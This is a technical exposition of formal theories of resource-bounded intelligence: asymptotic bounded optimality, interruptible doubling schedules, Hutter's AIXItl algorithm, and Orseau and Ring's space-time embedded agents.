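In ordinary complexity theory, p may take k times as long as its rival. Running k times as long on the same machine is equivalent there to running for the same time on a machine k times faster. Russell and Subramanian explain in a footnote why they had to choose the faster machine. Their programs control their own running time and trade it against the quality of the answer, so a designer can't just let one run k times longer. For example, a program that computes until a herald announces the deadline has no fixed running time to multiply by k.

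Even when a program does have a fixed running time, multiplying that time can reduce the program's value. When each second of delay reduces the value by 0.05, r3 is worth 0.35 on M, where it takes 7 seconds. If it took 14 seconds, its recommendation would be no better and the delay would reduce its value by 0.7, to zero. On a machine twice as fast, r3 takes 3.5 seconds and is worth 0.525.

Slowing the whole environment by a factor of k would have the same effect as speeding up the machine. *Gym-Anything-RT* could do this because its computer tasks ran in software. Russell and Subramanian regard slowing the environment as a less realistic version of their own proposal, and for most agents they are right, since a hospital can buy a faster computer but can't slow down a patient's illness. Either way, the environment keeps changing while p computes, and ABO changes only how much p can compute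 per unit of the environment's time.

### Ordinary algorithms as a special case

An ordinary algorithm receives an input, computes and returns an answer. To describe this as a task environment, Russell and Subramanian make the input the agent's initial percept and define the value of a program as

V = u(T) if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is not

where T is the running time and u is any positive function that decreases as T grows. A correct answer is always worth something, and it is worth more the sooner it comes. Nothing else in the environment depends on how long the program takes.

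Theorem 8 states that a program is classically optimal for a problem exactly when it is worst-case ABO, with k as a factor of speed, in the corresponding task environments. The proof takes only a few steps. On kM, a program that needed time T on M needs T/k. Since u is decreasing, the lowest value at size n comes from the longest running time, so the ABO condition becomes

u(T_max(p, n)/k) ≥ u(T_max(p′, n))

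Because the function is decreasing, this holds exactly when T_max(p, n) ≤ k × T_max(p′, n), which is the condition for classical optimality. A program that sometimes answers wrongly has a lowest value of 0, so its lowest value cannot exceed that of a correct program.

The theorem shows that classical algorithms differ from agents in one assumption, that delay reduces the value of an answer but never changes which answer is correct. In mail sorting and chess, delay also changes the environment. ABO covers these cases too because V depends on the environment's whole history.

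### One program for every kind of time pressure

A manufacturer of mail sorters may not know how quickly letters will arrive at each post office. The bounded-optimal sequence of networks depends on the arrival rate, so each office would need its own program. Russell and Subramanian therefore looked for one program that would be ABO at every office.

A program is universally ABO for a family of value functions if it is ABO for every function in the family. The functions differ only in how value depends on time, and they all rank the possible actions in the same order. For example, the correct bin is better than the wrong one at every office, but the offices may have different deadlines, different probabilities of a deadline or different costs per second.

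To build such a program, they adapt a method that Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein had published in 1991. The designer chooses a time ε shorter than the running time of any program that does something. For each of the deadlines ε, 2ε, 4ε, 8ε and so on, the designer then finds a program that is ABO when that deadline is fixed and known. The universal program p_U runs these programs one after another:

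p_U = p_0, then p_1, then p_2, and so on, where p_j is ABO for a deadline at 2^j × ε

After running each program, p_U checks whether to stop and act on the best recommendation so far. The designer only has to solve problems with known deadlines, which are the easy kind. Theorem 1 showed this for sequences of rules.

### Where the factor of four comes from

Running the programs in sequence wastes time because the early, short runs become useless once a longer one finishes, and the run in progress at the deadline contributes nothing. Suppose the runs last 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 seconds. An interruption is worst just before a run finishes, when the agent has spent the time but doesn't yet have the answer.

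| Length of the current run (s) | Time when it finishes (s) | Longest completed run just before then (s) | Time divided by that run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 15 | 4 | 3.75 |
| 16 | 31 | 8 | 3.875 |

The ratio approaches 4 but never reaches it. If the longest completed run took L seconds, then all the completed runs together took just under 2L, and the unfinished run has taken up to another 2L. So an agent interrupted at time t has always completed a run longer than t/4.

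On a machine four times faster, p_U does as much by time t as it would have done by time 4t on M. By then it has finished running a program designed for a deadline at t or later, which would have taken at least t seconds on M. No program on M can give a better answer at time t. If the component programs are only ABO and need speed-ups k_0, k_1, k_2 and so on, p_U needs a speed-up of four times the largest of these. If they grow without limit, there is no largest one and the guarantee fails.

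*Scheduling Contract Algorithms on Multiple Processors* (Bernstein, Perkins and colleagues, 2002) calls this worst-case ratio the acceleration ratio, because the interruptible program would have to run faster by that factor to match one that knew the deadline. If each run is a times as long as the one before, the ratio is a²/(a − 1), a formula that *Contract Scheduling With Predictions* (Angelopoulos and Kamali, 2020) uses to compare schedules. The ratio is 4 when a = 2. It rises to 4.5 when a = 1.5, because the agent spends too long on short runs, and also when a = 3, because the agent loses too much time to the unfinished run.

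Zilberstein, Charpillet and Chassaing (1999) proved in *Real-Time Problem-Solving with Contract Algorithms* that no sequence of runs on a single processor, however irregular, has a ratio below 4. Under very mild assumptions, only doubling schedules reach this ratio, according to *Decision-Theoretic Approaches for Improved Learning-Augmented Algorithms* (2025). So a designer with one processor and no further information can't guarantee a factor below four for every deadline.

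With more processors the factor falls, because some can work on long runs while others finish short ones. Bernstein and colleagues proved that the best ratio for m processors is (m + 1)^((m+1)/m)/m, which is about 2.6 for two processors and 1.4 for ten, and approaches 1 as m grows. Random choices also help. In online bidding, a player raises a bid until it reaches an unknown target and pays the sum of all the bids. If the sequence of bids is fixed in advance, this problem is equivalent to scheduling the runs, and doubling the bid each time gives the best ratio, 4. *Learning-Augmented Online Bidding in Stochastic Settings* (Angelopoulos and Simon, 2025) describes a randomised strategy whose expected cost is at most e (about 2.72) times the target, which is the best possible.

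A prediction of the deadline can halve the factor. Angelopoulos and Kamali stretch or shrink all the runs in a doubling schedule so that one of them finishes exactly at the predicted time. The ratio is then 2 if the prediction is right and at most 4 if it is wrong. But if the interruption comes even slightly before the predicted time, the longest run is unfinished and the ratio goes back to 4. Scheduling that run to finish 20% early gives a ratio of 2.5 for a correct prediction, and the run still finishes in time if the deadline is up to 20% earlier than predicted.

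### The three rules on a faster machine

Russell and Subramanian work through the construction with their three rules. The fastest rule takes 2 seconds, so they set ε to 1 second. No rule finishes by a deadline at 1 second, so p_0 is the null program, which does nothing. The best rule is r1 for deadlines at 2 and 4 seconds and r3 for a deadline at 8 seconds. The universal program therefore begins

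null, r1, r1, r3

On a machine four times faster, r1 takes 0.5 seconds and r3 takes 1.75 seconds. The agent has a recommendation of quality 0.2 after 0.5 seconds, repeats r1 to no purpose until second 1, and has a recommendation of quality 0.7 at 2.75 seconds. If the deadline is equally likely at any moment in 10 seconds, it falls between these two recommendations with a probability of 0.225 and after the second with a probability of 0.725. The expected value is

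0.225 × 0.2 + 0.725 × 0.7 ≈ 0.55

The bounded-optimal program on the original machine has a value of 0.25. Most of the difference comes from the hardware, since the best program on the faster machine, r3 alone, has a value of about 0.58. Universality lowers the agent's value by only 0.025 here, the combined effect of running r1 a second time and finishing r3 half a second later.

The example also needs less than the full factor of four. A machine 2.2 times faster would be enough for p_U to match every program on M at every moment, because r3 would finish at second 5, the earliest r2 could finish on M. The proof uses four because it has to cover every possible set of rules, including sets in which each program uses all the time before its deadline.

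In the simulated mail sorter, Russell and Subramanian ran a universal program on a machine four times faster and varied the average interval between letters. Across the whole range of intervals, the universal program had higher throughput and accuracy than the bounded-optimal program on the original machine. Their theory guarantees this, so the simulation illustrates the result but adds no evidence for it.

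### Knowing when to stop

So far, the construction ensures that p_U has a good enough recommendation at every moment, but the agent must also act on it at a suitable time. When each second of delay reduces the action's value by a fixed amount, the right time to act depends on that amount, and p_U contains no information about it.

Theorem 9 covers cases where value depends on time in a known way, such as a fixed deadline or a fixed cost per second. The designer gives p_U an aspiration level, the quality that an ABO program for that value function has reached when it acts. p_U stops as soon as one of its components reaches this level, and on a fast enough machine it stops no later than that ABO program. With a cost of 0.05 per second, the best program on M is r3, so the aspiration level is 0.7. On the machine four times faster, p_U continues past both results from r1 and stops when r3 finishes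 at 2.75 seconds, for a value of 0.7 − 0.14 = 0.56.

The agent is then satisficing in Simon's sense. But to set the level, the designer must know how well a specialised program would do, which is part of the work a universal program was supposed to save them. The program is universal only in that its code stays the same when the level changes.

Theorem 10 covers uncertain deadlines with a herald. If p_U stops when the herald arrives, it is universally ABO and needs no aspiration level. Neither theorem covers an uncertain deadline without a herald.

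### Building larger systems

Universal programs can serve as components of larger ones. A mail sorter might use one program to find the address on the envelope and another to read the postcode. The designer then has to divide the available time between them, and the best division depends on the total, which may be unknown. Russell and Subramanian point out that a designer who can find the best division for every known total can apply the doubling construction again, to the whole system. Zilberstein and Russell showed in 1993 that the computation needed to divide the time grows only in proportion to the size of the system if the components form a tree and each has a limited number of branches.

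Russell and Subramanian also speculate that ABO designs should stay the same over fairly wide variations in machine speed and size, as long as the machine is neither very small nor powerful enough to compute the classically optimal decision. The three rules fit this description. With the uniform deadline, r2 stops being bounded-optimal once the machine is more than 20% faster, but remains ABO until the machine is about 2.45 times faster. Beyond that point, r3 alone is worth more than 0.5, and r2 can't match it at any speed.

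### What the slack gives up

The customer who buys a mail sorter gets M, not the faster machine kM. An agent that is four times too slow may miss every deadline, whereas a sorting algorithm that is four times slower than necessary still sorts the list. On M, p_U finishes r1 at second 2, finishes it again at second 4 and would finish r3 at second 11. With a deadline at 8 seconds, it has a recommendation worth 0.2, while r3 alone would have given it one worth 0.7. ABO does not limit this loss, so a proof that a program is ABO, unlike a proof that it is bounded-optimal, does not show that the program will perform well on the machine at hand.

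The size of k therefore matters. Russell and Subramanian say they would be happy with an ABO program "unless k were enormous", but they set no limit. Without one, the exhaustive chess program that loses every game on time meets the average-case definition with k = 10^50. On a machine 10^50 times faster, it would find perfect moves within the time limit, so no program on today's machine could outscore it. The worst-case definition is harder to satisfy in this way, because the same k must suffice as environments become more complex.

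The worst-case definition can instead have a large n0, which is a weakness because the definition ignores all environments up to that complexity. *2006* (2007), an essay on the history and prospects of artificial intelligence, describes a general search algorithm with a similar weakness. For any well-defined class of problems, the algorithm is almost as fast as the fastest possible method, apart from an added constant that does not depend on the particular problem. The constant makes little difference for large enough problems, but it may be too large for any practical application to ignore.

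*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) ranks system A above system B only if A can match every level of performance B reaches with no more work than B. This standard has no k to inflate, but it leaves many programs unranked. For example, rule r1 reaches a quality of 0.2 in 2 seconds, before r3 has produced anything, but only r3 ever reaches 0.7. Neither ranks above the other, so a designer choosing between them still needs to know something about the deadline.

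## AIXItl: choosing among all short, fast programs

Russell and Subramanian define the best program for a machine, but a designer still has to find that program and specify how likely each environment is. Hutter wanted a single explicit algorithm for an unknown environment. Its only settings would be limits on computation, and it would do at least as well as any agent within those limits.

Hutter assumes that some program of reasonable length ℓ behaves intelligently if it has a reasonable computing time t per turn, and he calls this assumption the very basis of artificial intelligence. There are about 2^ℓ programs of that length, so an algorithm could run them all in every turn and use the best output, without anyone knowing which program is the intelligent one. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000), the first version of the theory, compares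 this with the old idea of monkeys at typewriters, one of which eventually produces Shakespeare. The hard part is to pick out the best output in a limited time.

Ideally, the algorithm would take no longer per turn than the agents it has to match. Hutter doubted that such an algorithm exists and settled for one that takes 2^ℓ times as long.

### A mixture of fast environments

Hutter's first attempt kept AIXI's design and restricted its hypotheses. Where AIXI's universal mixture ξ covers every computable environment, the time-limited mixture covers only environments ρ that a program of at most ℓ bits can compute within time t:

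ξ_tℓ(percepts, given actions) = the sum of 2^(−length(ρ)) × ρ(percepts, given actions) over every such ρ

Here ρ(percepts, given actions) is the probability that the environment ρ assigns to those percepts. As ℓ and t grow, the time-limited mixture approaches ξ. An agent that plans with this mixture should do well if its real environment is easy to compute. Hutter thought many prediction, classification and optimisation problems meet this condition. Chess may not, because the environment includes an opponent whose play can be very hard to compute. The chemistry of biomolecules may not be easy to compute either.

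To plan h turns ahead, the agent must consider every possible sequence of actions and percepts. If each player has 30 legal moves per turn, looking three moves ahead for both sides means considering 30^6, or 729 million, sequences. For each sequence, the agent runs up to 2^ℓ environment programs for time t. A brute-force planner that already knew the true environment would consider the same sequences but run only one program for each, so the agent, which starts without that knowledge, takes about 2^ℓ times as long.

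This result is weaker than it sounds, because it compares the agent only with brute-force planners. In chess, the agent would outplay any program that searches every continuation to a fixed depth, if the agent had 2^ℓ times as long to think. But a brute-force program plays very poorly in a reasonable amount of time. The comparison leaves out strong programs, which skip most continuations and reuse work from earlier moves. Hutter concluded that the agent would be useless in practice even if the factor of 2^ℓ did not matter.

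### The best vote

Hutter's next design limits the agent instead of the environment. A candidate is any program of at most ℓ bits that computes an action from the history within time t each turn. It might be a chess program that searches selectively, a neural network or a table of stored answers. It can keep unfinished work from one turn to the next, which he considers essential for any agent of practical interest. The prior is still ξ, which has no time limit, so the environment can be far harder to compute than any candidate.

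In every turn, the algorithm runs all the candidates and acts on the best output, a scheme that Hutter calls a best vote. The natural way to rank the outputs is by each candidate's expected future reward under ξ, as AIXI does, but this can't be computed. Hutter therefore makes each candidate output a claimed value along with its action, which is the candidate's own estimate of its future reward.

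Every candidate also receives the actions the agent actually took, which may differ from those the candidate recommended. A program that would have opened a chess game differently may still recommend the best move 20 turns later, so Hutter keeps all the candidates running.

### Why claims need proofs

If candidates could claim any value, the agent would follow the program with the highest claim, even if that claim was false. Among a million arbitrary programs, some will print an enormous number whatever the situation, and the agent would follow one of them in every turn. Comparing claims with later rewards would not solve the problem, because the true value is an average over all possible environments and the agent sees only one. The agent may also have lost the game by the time a claim turns out to be false.

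Hutter therefore admits only valid approximations. A program p is a valid approximation, written VA(p), if in every turn k and after every possible history

claimed value of p in turn k ≤ true expected reward of p from turn k onwards, under ξ

The algorithm uses a candidate program p only if VA(p) can be proved in a fixed system of formal logic. VA(p) states that the rating p gives itself is never too high, though it may be too low.

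A lower bound on the true value can be proved even though nobody can compute the value itself. The true value is a sum over infinitely many environment programs, and if rewards are never negative, each program adds either nothing or a positive amount. (In chess, a loss would have to score 0 instead of −1.) A candidate can simulate a few environment programs, add up the weighted rewards and output the total so far as its claimed value. This total is a lower bound because the remaining programs can only add to it.

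In the earlier example, action A is rewarded only in a 10-bit environment and action B only in a 12-bit one. If B's reward is 5, B is worth 5/4,096 and A is worth 4/4,096, so AIXI takes B. But suppose the 12-bit environment is so slow to simulate that no candidate can establish anything about it within time t. A candidate can then claim 4/4,096 for A, but none can claim anything for B, so AIXItl takes A. If t is large enough for a candidate to simulate the 12-bit environment as well, it can claim 5/4,096 for B, and AIXItl switches to B.

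Hutter shows that for a sequence of such candidates, each computing for longer than the one before, the claimed values get arbitrarily close to the best achievable value. Requiring proofs therefore doesn't prevent the claimed values from approaching it, if ℓ, t and the permitted proof length are large enough.

A candidate can also take shortcuts, for example in an environment that rewards correct digits of π. The shortest program for the digits gives this environment most of its weight but may be slow, while a longer program computes them quickly. If a short enough proof shows that the two programs agree, the candidate can run the faster one and still claim the reward with the full weight of the shortest one.

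### The algorithm step by step

AIXItl has three settings: ℓ, t and ℓ_P, the maximum length of a proof. It prepares its candidates once, before the first turn:

1. Write out every binary string of length ℓ_P and read each one as a possible proof. Keep every program p for which one of the strings proves VA(p).
2. Discard the programs longer than ℓ.
3. Put a time limit on the rest. If a program has not produced a claim and an action within t steps of a turn, stop it, set its claim to zero and give it an arbitrary action.

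It then repeats four steps in every turn:

4. Run every remaining program on the history so far, continuing from where it stopped in the previous turn.
5. Find the program with the highest claimed value.
6. Take the action that this program recommends.
7. Receive the next percept, including the reward, and return to step 4.

Suppose three programs remain after the preparation. In the first turn, the first program outputs "left" with a claimed value of 0.30, the second outputs "right" with a claimed value of 0.45, and the third runs out of time, so its claimed value is zero. AIXItl goes right. In the second turn, the first program's input shows that the agent went right. The program computes an action from there with a claimed value of 0.50, while the second program's claimed value is now only 0.20, so AIXItl takes the first program's action. A different program can control the agent in each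 turn, and AIXItl itself does no planning beyond picking the highest claimed value.

### What Theorem 14 guarantees

To state his main result, Hutter ranks agents by their claimed values. He calls p "effectively more or equally intelligent" than p′ if the claimed value of p is at least as high as that of p′ in every turn and after every possible history.

Theorem 14 states that AIXItl is effectively more or equally intelligent than any program p that has length at most ℓ, takes at most time t per turn, and has a proof of VA(p) of length at most ℓ_P. AIXItl depends on ℓ, t and ℓ_P but not on p.

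The proof is almost immediate. Any such program survives the preparation, so its claim is on the list in every turn, and AIXItl adopts the highest claim on the list. The theorem is powerful because it covers every technique that fits within the limits, including those nobody has invented. Hutter's informal summary is that if any computable solution to the problems of artificial intelligence exists, AIXItl is such a solution. Hutter's steps specify AIXItl completely, whereas nobody knows how to write down a bounded-optimal chess program. AIXItl's designer also doesn't have to decide which environments the agent will meet, because ξ gives every computable environment some weight.

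However, the theorem compares claimed values, not rewards. Since all claims are valid, the program that AIXItl follows is worth at least as much as any other program's claimed value, but it may be worth less than another program's true value. For example, if one program would collect 0.9 but its highest justifiable claim is 0.2, and another would collect 0.3 and claims 0.3, AIXItl follows the second program, even though it would collect less.

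AIXItl may also fail to receive the reward that the winning program claimed. A claim refers to the reward a program would receive if it stayed in control and ran without a time limit, because the proof in step 1 concerns the program before step 3 adds the limit. Suppose a program claims 0.8 in the first turn because it would find a winning move in the second turn after a very long calculation. AIXItl takes the action it recommends. In the second turn, AIXItl stops the program after t steps and follows another one, which may be unable to use the resulting position. The agent can therefore miss the reward even though the claim was valid and the theorem holds.

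*Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, an early short version of the work, accurately states that the algorithm always has a higher "rating" than any program that meets the conditions. Later summaries are less precise. The summary of Hutter's book *Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2005) calls AIXItl superior to any other agent bounded by time t and space ℓ. This leaves out the comparison of claims and the need for a proof, and the word "other" wrongly suggests that AIXItl itself runs within time t.

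### The cost of a turn

Theorem 14 also gives the costs. In the notation below, O(x) means growing no faster than x, apart from constant factors.

- Preparation: O(ℓ_P² · 2^ℓ_P)
- Computing time per turn: O(2^ℓ · t)
- Length of AIXItl's own code: O(log(ℓ · t · ℓ_P))

The code is short because it contains only a fixed procedure and the three settings. Each turn takes a long time because AIXItl may have to run 2^ℓ programs for t steps each. The table shows the time per turn if t steps take 1 millisecond and every string of ℓ bits survives the preparation and runs for all t steps.

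| Length limit ℓ | Number of candidates | Time per turn |
|---|---|---|
| 20 bits | about 1 million | 17 minutes |
| 30 bits | about 1 billion | 12 days |
| 40 bits | about 1 trillion | 35 years |
| 50 bits | about 1,000 trillion | 36,000 years |

Even an AIXItl agent limited to programs of at most 20 bits is slow, and those programs are far too short for most purposes, since 20 bits hold only two and a half characters of ordinary text.

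The limit t applies to the candidate programs but not to AIXItl itself, which is always too slow to belong to the class of agents it provably matches. With ℓ = 20, AIXItl takes 17 minutes per turn to match programs that take a millisecond, and the theorem doesn't show that it can match a program that also has 17 minutes. The designer would have to raise t to 17 minutes to cover that program, and AIXItl would then need 35 years per turn.

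Asymptotic bounded optimality also gives a program more computation than its rivals, but the same factor k must be enough against all of them. Hutter's factor doubles with each bit added to the maximum length of a rival. His turn-taking protocol doesn't penalize this, because the environment waits until AIXItl finishes computing.

The preparation takes far longer still. Even if ℓ_P were only 100 bits, the preparation would need about 10^34 steps. At a billion steps per second, that would take 4 × 10^17 years, about 30 million times the age of the universe. A useful ℓ_P would have to be much larger, because a proof about a program has to include a description of the program. Hutter concedes that the bound on time per turn has limited practical significance, since the preparation would take longer than any reasonable number of turns.

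He suggested replacing blind enumeration with a cleverer method, such as an advanced theorem prover. Automated proof has since improved a lot. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a report that Hutter co-wrote, lists recent mathematical results by AI, including a proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time under an outside force. Such a system might find useful valid programs much sooner than enumeration would. But Theorem 14 covers every program with a short enough proof only because the enumeration misses none, so a selective search would also need some guarantee about what it leaves out.

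### Good programs with low claims

Hutter lists several limitations of AIXItl besides its computation time. One is that it favours programs that can justify their actions. A program might find good actions quickly but take unreasonably long to establish a high claim for them. Hutter doubts that, above a certain level of complexity, the search for a good action is completely separate from some process of justifying it. He admits that turning this justification into an estimate of expected reward may take unreasonably long.

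A network in the mail sorter might read 99% of postcodes correctly, and its designer could justify using it by testing it on real letters. But those tests don't prove a lower bound on its average reward over all computable environments, so its claimed reward must be zero. AIXItl would choose a much worse reader with a provable claim of 0.01. Theorem 14 still holds for the network, but it guarantees only that AIXItl's claim is at least zero.

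Another limitation arises when control passes between programs, because one program may steer the environment into a situation that only it can handle well. Hutter points out that in chess it is usually hard to take over another player's game. He expects no difficulty when the environment consists of independent episodes, because a better player can take over between games. The mail sorter works in such an environment, since each letter is a separate episode. Changing programs halfway through several weeks of treating a patient could do real harm, because the treatment does not divide into independent episodes.

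Finally, some programs may be valid approximations but have no proof of it, or none short enough for ℓ_P. Hutter's account of valid approximation contains a partial answer. A program can check its own claim in every turn and replace it with zero whenever the check fails. Such a program is easy to prove valid, because the proof only has to show that the program contains a working check. But the check adds to the program's length and running time, so a good program that only just fits within ℓ and t has no room for it.

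### Learning from few observations

Hutter thinks AIXItl resembles one aspect of human thinking. A person also considers several reactions, estimates their consequences as well as time allows and chooses the one that seems best. But people do this without rigorous proofs or checking every possible behaviour, and Hutter considers AIXItl inferior to them in this respect "only" in computing time, not in the quality of its outputs.

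Hutter deliberately separates data efficiency, which is how few turns an agent needs in order to learn, from efficiency in computing time. He describes this separation as one of the key insights that made an elegant theory possible.

He illustrates it with a message encrypted by RSA, a method based on the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who knows the product can encrypt a message, but decrypting it is easy only for someone who knows the two primes. If AIXI receives the product and an encrypted message, a short program can find the primes by trying one number after another, and then decrypt the message. Because the program is short, it has a high weight in ξ, and AIXI needs very little information to single it out. Decryption is therefore easy when difficulty is measured in turns, even if the program would run for longer than anyone could wait. The example works for any code that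 is simple to describe and slow to break, so it doesn't depend on how secure RSA is today.

AIXItl makes computing time part of the theory again. A candidate that cannot find the primes within t steps has a claim of zero for that turn. Hutter adds that, with enough preparation, AIXItl could find the primes once and then decrypt easily, although no practical amount of preparation would be enough.

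Even so, AIXItl limits computation time but does not reward using less of it. A candidate that answers after one step has no advantage over one that makes the same claim after t steps. In Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter, by contrast, the faster of two equally accurate networks is worth more if letters may arrive at any moment.

### Later accounts of AIXItl

Hutter has never presented AIXItl as a practical design. The summary of his 2005 book places it within a "preliminary computable AI theory" and describes the factor of 2^ℓ as too large for a direct implementation. It also mentions a general search algorithm, like the one described in *2006*, that is nearly as fast as the fastest method apart from some added terms. Using it in AIXItl would remove the factor of 2^ℓ but add a constant that Hutter described in 2003 as even larger than the existing one. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines*,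 which proposes programs that rewrite themselves after proving that the change is an improvement, presents AIXItl as a response to the intractability of AIXI.

Looking back in 2012, Hutter described AIXItl as provably optimal but still computationally intractable. He gave more attention to MC-AIXI-CTW, an approximation of AIXI that had learned noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pacman by trial and error, without being given the rules. It replaces the universal mixture with a restricted family of predictive models, and samples possible futures instead of examining them all. Its successes are evidence that approximations of AIXI can learn, but not that AIXItl can, because MC-AIXI-CTW doesn't enumerate programs or prove anything about their value estimates. Hutter, Quarel and Catt (2024) teach the same two techniques for approximating AIXI in *An Introduction to Universal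 Artificial Intelligence*.

Some later descriptions of AIXItl differ on what ℓ and t limit. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) presents a family of agents with no fixed limit on program length or computing time, and argues that they cover more environments than AIXItl. It treats ℓ and t as limits on the environment, which is true of the time-limited mixture that Hutter abandoned. In the best-vote algorithm, they limit the candidate programs, and the environment can be any in ξ. Sunehag avoids the confusion by noting that Hutter considered both kinds of limit.

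*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that a machine cannot, in general, eventually settle on AIXI's exact action, correcting Hutter's earlier statement that it could. If two actions have exactly the same value, the machine's estimates of them may keep overtaking each other, and no general procedure can detect the tie. The usual formula for an unlimited lifetime adds another problem because it depends on the environment producing percepts forever. Leike and Hutter showed that a machine can still approximate an agent whose value is within any chosen margin of the best. Valid approximation is unaffected because it needs only lower bounds on value. But Hutter's expectation that AIXItl would behave like AIXI as its limits grow can mean at most that its actions become nearly as good as AIXI's, not that they become the same.

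Recent work on universal agents often uses a different standard. For example, Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, prove that their agent eventually comes within a chosen margin of the best possible value in its actual environment, provided that its hypotheses include a correct one. Unlike Theorem 14, their theorem concerns true value, but it sets no limit on computing time.

Genewein and colleagues still treat AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence, and accept that algorithms can approach it from below. They judge brute-force versions to be of more theoretical than practical interest, because equal gains in intelligence would require rapidly growing amounts of computation. In AIXItl, for example, each bit added to ℓ doubles the time per turn. They also point out that AIXI cannot consider itself part of its environment, a problem that more computation would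 not solve. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the resulting failures.

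## The view that the world must compute the agent

In both definitions so far, the agent and its environment affect each other only through actions and percepts. Russell and Subramanian's machine M turns a program, an internal state and a percept into an action, and never wears out. AIXItl calculates on a tape that the environment cannot read. A mail sorter's computer, however, interacts with its surroundings in other ways. It warms the room it stands in, somebody with access to it can read or change its memory, and a burst pipe can destroy it.

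Orseau and Ring, in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), compare this arrangement to dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the physical world. They warn that an agent may take serious risks if it doesn't recognise that something outside could alter its memory or its computer. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau says that even a separated agent can foresee that a falling anvil will crush its body, because its sensors and limbs belong to the environment. He says the separation is safe as long as the brain cannot break or age and is unaffected by drugs, heat, acceleration and magnetic fields. Computers don't meet these conditions, and Orseau adds that source code is even easier to tamper with than a human brain.

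Orseau and Ring base their case on the fact that any program someone runs is part of the world and is computed by it. A definition that leaves this out can rank two programs as equal even when one of them would overheat its own processor. Their alternative starts from the older definitions and removes the separation between the agent and the world in stages.

### Joining the two definitions

Orseau and Ring first combine AIXI's universal mixture, which spares the designer from choosing a probability for each environment, with a limited machine like the one in bounded optimality. The machine performs t steps of computation per interaction and has ℓ bits of memory, which hold both the agent's code and its working data. (In AIXItl, ℓ limits only the code.)

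The agent can rewrite itself. At step k, the program p_k receives the latest percept and outputs an action a_k together with a complete program p_{k+1} for the next step. Percepts carry over to the next step only if p_k writes them into p_{k+1}. If p_k does not finish within t computation steps, the machine outputs default values. A program can spread a long calculation over several interactions by storing the unfinished part in its successor and outputting null actions in the meantime.

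Let h be the history of actions and percepts before step k, and h′ the same history extended by the action a_k and the percept o_k. The value of p_k is

V(p_k, h) = the sum, over every a_k, p_{k+1} and o_k, of P(a_k, p_{k+1}) × ρ(o_k | h, a_k) × [γ_k × u(h′) + V(p_{k+1}, h′)]

Here P is the probability that p_k outputs this action and this successor, and ρ is the probability that the environment returns o_k. The utility u lies between 0 and 1. The weights γ_k determine how much each step counts and add up to 1, which keeps the total finite. The best agent is the initial program p_1 that has the highest value among all programs within both limits.

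Unlike AIXItl, this agent makes all its decisions within t steps. The best program is computable, although nobody can compute which program it is. Its computation is still private, in the sense that ρ in the formula depends on past actions and percepts but not on the sequence of programs that produced them.

### Letting the environment change the code

In the next version, which Orseau and Ring call space embedding, the agent's code and memory are stored in the environment. The program p_k only proposes a successor, and the environment determines the actual p_{k+1}. The actual successor may be identical to the proposed one, but it could differ if, for example, a technician installed an update or a virus deleted a line.

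Separate channels for actions and percepts are then no longer needed. The environment can read an action from the agent's memory and write a percept into it, so both are changes to the same stored bits. The agent can also, in principle, predict what will happen to its own code, for example that engineers will make it more efficient or connect new sensors. According to Orseau and Ring, neither AIXI nor AIXItl can make such predictions even in principle.

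Space embedding also means that no agent can do as well as every other agent in all environments, even in the long run. For any agent, there is an environment that can read the agent's code and gives a reward of 0 at every step to that agent and 1 to all others.

At this stage, time and memory are no longer limited. An external device with unlimited computing power runs the agent's code and returns the result at once. Space embedding therefore models tampering but ignores the time and memory that computation needs, so in that respect it is further from real computers than the 1995 definition.

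### Letting the environment run the code

Space-time embedding removes the external device. Orseau and Ring stress that they mean more than running the agent and the environment on the same computer. The environment's own laws carry out the agent's calculations, as the laws of physics do for a real processor. Since the environment now produces the proposed successor and also decides what becomes of it, the two operations merge into one, and the equation becomes shorter:

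V(p_1 … p_{k−1}) = the sum, over every possible p_k, of ρ(p_k | p_1 … p_{k−1}) × [γ_k × u(p_1 … p_k) + V(p_1 … p_k)]

best agent = the p_1 with the highest V(p_1), among all programs of at most ℓ bits

The first program, p_1, is the bit string that the designers put into the world. Each later p_k is whatever the agent's part of the world contains at step k. The term ρ(p_k | p_1 … p_{k−1}) is the probability that the environment turns the earlier contents into p_k. Orseau and Ring suggest thinking of ρ as a universal mixture adjusted for everything people already know about the world. The utility u scores the sequence so far, γ_k again weights the step, and the last V is the expected value of everything that follows. In the interview with MIRI, Orseau asks which initial setting of the bits in a block of memory, on some computer in a realistic world, leads to the best expected future.

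The definition no longer includes the parameter t because the environment determines how much computing the agent gets. Between one step and the next, the program computes as much as the laws of its world and the state of its hardware allow. A separate limit would either be redundant or contradict the environment. The amount of computing can also change, since an agent might improve its hardware.

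The limit ℓ remains because the environment has no influence on p_1. A longer program can hold prepared responses to more situations, and when nothing is yet known about the environment, the best program might be infinitely long. Orseau and Ring interpret ℓ as the number of bits that programmers are willing to write. The limit applies only at the start, and from the second step on, the agent can grow or shrink as its environment allows.

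### A heart in the Game of Life

Orseau and Ring illustrate the definition with a cellular automaton such as John Conway's Game of Life. The world is an infinite grid of cells, each live or dead. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. The agent starts as a square of cells, for example 100 by 100 if ℓ is 10,000. The cells around it can be in any state.

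The square contains a pattern that Orseau and Ring call the agent's heart. The utility is 1 while the heart is intact and 0 otherwise. Gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, may arrive from outside and destroy the heart. The best p_1 is the initial square that keeps the heart intact for the longest expected time. Orseau and Ring suggest that if ℓ is large enough, the agent may have to learn about its surroundings and respond to them intelligently.

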